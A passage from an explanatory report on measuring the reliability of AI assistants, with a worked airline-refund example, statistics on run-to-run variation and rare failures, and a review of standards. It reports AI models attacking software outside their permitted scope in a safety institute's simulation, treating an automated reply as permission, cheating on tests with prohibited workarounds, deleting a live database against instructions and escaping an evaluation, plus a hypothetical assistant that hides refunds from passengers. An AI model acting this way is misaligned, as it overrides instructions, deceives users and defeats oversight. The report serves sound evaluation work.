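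In stage 3, the airline repeats the set at regular intervals and whenever a lightweight change monitor raises an alarm. If the airline itself changes the model or the software around it, it should start again from stage 1, because the old noise floor was measured on a different system.

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) propose a similar order for technical standards. Testers would fix seeds and software versions for a baseline, then measure sensitivity under controlled changes that resemble real use. Bisconti and Galisai define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation, arguing that it can't mean identical output. That definition suits an airline that rents its model and can't restore the model's exact state, but it is too loose for an auditor replaying one disputed refund, who needs the same reply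 rather than a similar average.

### A worked example

Suppose the airline tests 200 requests in 5 wordings each and runs every version 5 times, which makes 5,000 attempts. Each result is 1 for a correct refund decision and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of the results has three parts:

- between tasks, V = 0.10, because some requests are harder than others
- between wordings of one task, U = 0.02
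- between runs of one wording, R = 0.04

They add up to 0.16, which is the variance of right-or-wrong results at 80% accuracy (0.8 × 0.2).

The airline can estimate these parts from its own results. To estimate R, it calculates the variance of the five runs for each wording of each request, then averages these variances. To estimate U, it averages the five runs of each wording and calculates the variance of those averages among wordings of the same request. In the example this variance is 0.028, but R/5, or 0.008, of it comes from variation between runs, so U is 0.02. To estimate V, it calculates the variance of the averages for whole requests, which is 0.1056, and subtracts U/5 and R/25 to get 0.10.

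The same numbers give the flip rates. Two results for one request differ with a probability of twice the variance between them:

flip rate between identical runs = 2R = 8%

flip rate between two wordings = 2(U + R) = 12%

The noise floor is 8%, and rewording the requests raises the flip rate by 4 points, to 12%. A single pair of runs on 200 requests would not have shown this, because the standard error would have been about 2 points for the 8% rate and about 3 points for the 4-point gap.

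With n tasks, w wordings and k runs, the standard error of the average score is

√(V/n + U/(nw) + R/(nwk)) = √(0.0005 + 0.00002 + 0.000008) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

With one wording and one run, the standard error would be √(0.16/200), or 2.8 points. The airline made 25 times as many attempts but reduced the error by less than a fifth, because nearly all of the remaining error comes from having only 200 tasks.

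The extra attempts are far more useful for detecting drift. If the airline used 200 new tasks in June, the standard error of the difference between May and June would be √2 × 2.3, or about 3.2 points. If it uses the same tasks and wordings on both dates, their effects cancel, and only the run noise remains:

√(2R/(nwk)) = √(0.08/5,000) = 0.4 percentage points

The airline could then detect a change of about 0.8 points, but with new tasks it might miss a change of 6 points. Keeping the tasks but writing new paraphrases would give 0.7 points, so most of the benefit comes from keeping the tasks.

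The table compares four ways to spend the testing budget, with the same tasks and wordings on both dates.

| Tasks × wordings × runs | Attempts per date | Standard error of the score | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 × 1 | 200 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 200 × 5 × 1 | 1,000 | 2.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 200 × 5 × 5 | 5,000 | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 1,000 × 5 × 1 | 5,000 | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |

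If the airline can write 1,000 good test requests, the last row is the best use of 5,000 attempts. But with only one run of each version, it can't tell wording effects from run noise, so it would still need to repeat some requests. Later rounds can also be smaller than the first. If the airline runs everything five times for the baseline and once for each monthly check, the standard error of the change is 0.7 points, and each check takes a fifth as many attempts as the baseline. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published a tool called optstop that keeps running tests where the results are still uncertain. Users of such a tool should fix the stopping rule beforehand, because a tester who stops as soon as the score looks good will overestimate it.

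These averages say little about any single request. An assistant that passes one request five times out of five could still fail it up to 45% of the time, at 95% confidence. For many metrics, even five to ten responses per item are too few for reliable significance tests, according to Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*

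### What the calculation assumes

The 2.3 points apply to similar requests in general only if the 200 are a random sample of them. The formula is also valid only if each wording's effect is specific to its request. If the airline writes all its paraphrases in the same five styles and the assistant does worse with one of them, that style lowers the score on every request, and adding more requests won't average the effect away.

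The figure of 0.4 points is less reliable because it assumes that runs are independent, when all the runs on one date share the same server load and software. If conditions on a typical day move the whole score by 1 point, the standard error of the change is about 1.5 points, nearly four times as large. The airline should therefore spread its unchanged runs over several days before it decides what counts as drift.

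The figure also describes change only on these 200 requests. Suppose an update makes the assistant fail 10 requests that it always passed and pass 10 that it always failed. The score stays the same, but a different 200 requests might have shown a net gain or loss. If the update has similarly mixed effects on requests in general, the standard error of the estimated change across them is about 2.3 points, and repeating the same 200 requests won't reduce it.

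### Failures too rare to appear

An average accurate to half a point can still miss a failure that costs more than all the others together. If a failure happens with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, the airline can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 such runs, the bound is about 1%. If one of the n runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

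A small sample can easily miss a serious behaviour, as a recent test by the UK institute shows. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI put three OpenAI models through a simulated security exercise and counted how often each attacked software outside the permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

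| Rate per run | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 29.2% | 3% | 9 |
| 6.3% | 52% | 47 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

A tester who ran GPT-5.6 Sol ten times would have had about an even chance of reporting that it never did this. The zero for GPT-5.5 may also reflect too few runs. The other two percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If AISI also ran GPT-5.5 48 times, the model's true rate could be as high as 6%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's measured rate.

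AISI measured these rates in one set-up, with the safeguards that normally block such activity switched off. Its main stated limitation was that the models may have noticed the simulation. When it clarified in the instructions what was in scope, GPT-6 Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. A different reply might have changed the rate. Testers should therefore vary the instructions and the simulated user's replies when they look for rare failures, as they would for ordinary ones.

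The same arithmetic applies when every run succeeds. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack in all 12 of its runs. That is strong evidence that it can do the task, but it is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. (With so few runs, 3/n slightly overestimates this limit.) A configuration error had also started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, so the model succeeded consistently at an easier task than the one AISI meant to test.

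The most important condition for the bound is that the attempts are independent. The airline's 5,000 attempts cover only 200 requests, so if the assistant makes no dangerous errors, a cautious bound on the rate for new requests is 3/200, or 1.5%. A bound of 3/5,000, or 0.06%, would treat repeats of the same request as independent. If a failure always happens on one rare kind of request and never on others, repeating 200 requests that don't include that kind won't reveal it.

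Retesting can also make the bound meaningless. A system that misbehaves in 6.3% of runs passes a ten-run test 52% of the time. If the developer retests it after changes that have no effect, it has an 89% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. After a failure, the airline should restart the count with new cases and report the failed attempts.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average so that good scores elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. Their separate safety score is

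safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of violations)

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Even this score can hide the difference that matters. An assistant that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. The airline should look at the two factors separately.

When an error must be very rare, testing is the wrong way to guard against it. To show that the assistant sends a refund to the wrong card less than once in 10,000 requests, the airline would need about 30,000 varied runs without such an error. It would be cheaper to have ordinary software block any payment that goes to a card other than the one that bought the ticket, or that exceeds the ticket price. The airline can check this rule directly, and the rule works however the model behaves.

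### What standards and laws ask for

The closest thing to an official guide for benchmark testing is NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft, which NIST released on 30 January 2026 and opened to comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early October 2026.

According to a comment that Princeton University researchers sent to NIST, the draft covers sensitivity analyses, the number of trials per item and the reporting of results for individual items. It also distinguishes variation due to sampling a model's answers from variation due to the choice of test items. But it deals mainly with capability, and it treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and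 reliability an objective in its own right. They also ask for tests with structured changes to prompts, data formats and tool behaviour, a breakdown of variance by task, and reports on worst cases and the severity of failures. Their advice is not binding, and NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments it received.

NIST's draft already has some international influence. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on it. NAAIMES is a network of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, that works on methods for testing advanced AI. The document advises testers to use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare a model at different times, as stage 3 requires. It leaves agent reliability to other documents, including the Princeton study. In August 2026, NIST also published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for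 Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft framework for organisations that want to design their own tests. Comments on it closed on 6 October.

The European Union's AI Act has legal force, but only for certain systems. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Article 72 requires their providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. The two articles touch on all three measures, but neither specifies how many runs or wordings a test needs or how much variation is too much. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An airline's refund assistant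 would probably not count as high-risk.

Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai propose that those standards require confidence intervals for safety-related results, reports of variance across runs and hardware, and a rule, fixed in advance, for when a change triggers a new evaluation. These proposals are not part of an adopted standard.

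The most detailed plan comes from finance. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a document that states what a particular agent may do, how independently, in which setting and under which controls, and gives the evidence that the agent stays within those limits. The testers set minimum results, called floors, before the runs begin, and failing a safety floor blocks the profile however good the average is. The plan calls for repeated runs and controlled perturbations, with the results kept separate instead of combined into one score.

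Each profile also has an expiry date and a list of changes that make it invalid, such as a new model version that could alter the tested behaviour. This is a sensible way to handle drift, though it works only if someone notices the change. A buyer should also check a profile's level. At Level 1, nobody has run the agent, and the institution only describes what it believes it has deployed. At Level 2, the institution tests its own agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor does.

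The profile is a working draft that Hsu's group circulated for comment in September 2026, so no bank has to use it. It fills a gap left by the US federal banking agencies, whose April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI.

| Document | Force in October 2026 | Repeated runs | Changed conditions | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | A setting to choose | Sensitivity analyses | Tracking of results |
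| Princeton University comment | Advice to NIST | A basic requirement | Prompts, environment and faults | Tracking of reliability as well as accuracy |
| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 72 | Law, with duties postponed | Consistent performance, no method given | Robustness, no method given | Monitoring throughout the system's life |
| Profile by Hsu and colleagues | Working draft | Required, number set in each test plan | Controlled perturbations | Expiry date and list of invalidating changes |

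### Who should decide how much variation is acceptable?

None of these documents gives the airline a limit such as "no more than 2% of refunds may change after rewording". Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general standard can't set one, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the tests and separate standards for each sector set the limits. Hsu's group lets each institution choose its own controls, subject to its regulators, and then tests whether those controls work.

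The company that uses the system, here the airline, is an obvious choice to set the limit because it knows what its errors cost and how many its clerks can correct. But passengers bear some of that cost. The airline loses money when the assistant overpays and saves money when it underpays, so it may tolerate underpayments more readily. If the law entitles passengers to a refund, the airline shouldn't be free to decide how many of them will fail to get it. A regulator or a consumer body could set the limit on underpayments and let the airline set the limit on overpayments.

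Singapore AISI suggests two ways to choose a limit when nobody has set one. Evaluators can list failures they will not tolerate even once, and they can compare the system with its previous version, with similar systems or with people doing the same work. The airline could give the same 200 requests to several clerks. If the clerks disagree on 6% of them, an assistant with a flip rate of 3% is more consistent than the staff. The comparison is imperfect because different clerks tend to make different mistakes, while one fault in the assistant can affect every passenger who makes the same kind of request.

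The limit should also depend on how much the assistant does alone, since a person who reviews each action can catch its errors. Hsu's group warns that the reviewer may stop paying attention. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and clerks catch 80% of its mistakes, 2% of passengers get the wrong result. If the clerks approve almost everything and catch only 20% of the mistakes, 8% do. The airline can measure how many mistakes clerks catch by occasionally inserting a wrong refund, with the payment blocked, and seeing whether the clerk rejects it. If the clerks miss most of these, the airline should apply the limits it would set for an assistant that works alone.

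However the airline chooses its limit, it has to allow for measurement error. Suppose it will accept a drop of at most 2 points from the approved score. A test with one wording and one run might show no drop, but with a standard error of 2 points, it can't rule out a true drop of nearly 4. If the airline treats "no significant change" as a pass, testers can make a pass more likely by testing the assistant less. It is safer to require evidence that the drop is smaller than 2 points. The full design, with its margin of about 0.8, would meet that requirement whenever the measured drop was below 1.2 points, provided the day-to-day variation is negligible.

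### Passing without being trustworthy

An assistant that passes all three stages has given steady results for the requests, wordings and configurations tested, over the test period. The airline could not conclude from this alone that the assistant is trustworthy.

The most obvious gap in the test is that a system can be stable but wrong. The paired requests and the accuracy score detect this only if the answer key is right. If the airline has misread its own fare rules, the assistant's refunds can match the key for years and still be wrong.

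A system can also be stable and misaligned. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something other than what its users want. Suppose the refund assistant has learned to save the airline money. It pays every passenger who asks for a refund, because the test checks those decisions, but when a passenger asks only "What are my options?", it never mentions that a refund is available. No request in the test set covers that question, so the assistant passes. Greater consistency would make this worse, because the assistant would mislead every such passenger instead of some of them.

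GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice of test can matter. OpenAI's documentation reports that it respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra went outside that scope more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be correct, since the tests used different tasks and AISI had turned some safeguards off. A model can improve in everyday work and get worse in one unusual situation, so either result alone would have been a misleading guide to the other.

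Finally, developers can tune a system to the test, even without cheating. If the airline's developers adjust the assistant's instructions every month until the same 200 requests pass, those requests gradually stop representing what passengers ask. Agents can also take shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found workarounds or prohibited actions by all five models it examined in cybersecurity tests, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A pass obtained that way doesn't show that the system has the skill the task was supposed to measure.

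The usual protection is to keep the test secret. NIST has begun a programme that evaluates models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hsu's group proposes a hidden set of scenarios that changes regularly. Changing the scenarios conflicts with stage 3, which needs the same requests each time. The airline can keep a fixed set to measure drift and a fresh set to detect tuning. Detecting tuning is much less precise, because comparing two different sets of 200 requests has a standard error of about 3.2 points. A gap of less than about 6 points between the familiar requests and the new ones could be chance.

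### Do good results predict fewer failures in use?

The protocol would be most valuable if systems that pass it later failed less often with real customers. In their list of open problems in AI measurement, Keller and colleagues at NIST include how well evaluations before deployment predict performance, risks and effects afterwards.

Rabanser's group points to agents that did serious damage despite their developers' confidence in them, including Replit's programming assistant, which deleted a live database against instructions. These cases show that capability tests can miss important failures. But the group gives no earlier scores for these agents, so the cases don't show that a consistency or robustness score would have predicted the failures.

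AISI's simulation comes closer because it drew on information from earlier incidents, such as one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and attacked the company Hugging Face. AISI considers it possible that GPT-6 Astra would attempt similar behaviour outside a simulation. But the incidents came before the test, so the simulation recreated a known kind of failure. That shows the scenario is realistic, but prediction requires finding a failure before it happens. AISI describes detecting new kinds of failure as an urgent open question.

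A direct study would score many systems before release, record their failures in use, and check whether the reliability scores predict those failures better than accuracy alone. The airline could run a small version on its own assistant. Its clerks already work out the right answer for a random sample of 100 requests each month, so it could send each of those requests through a test copy five more times and note whether the results agree.

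Suppose that after six months the clerks have found 60 errors in 600 requests. The assistant got 30 wrong out of the 90 requests on which the test copy gave mixed results (33%), and 30 wrong out of the 510 on which the copy always gave the same result (6%). Inconsistency would then be a useful warning, and the airline could send requests with mixed results to a clerk before paying. This check would still miss half of the errors, because on those requests the assistant gives the same wrong answer every time.
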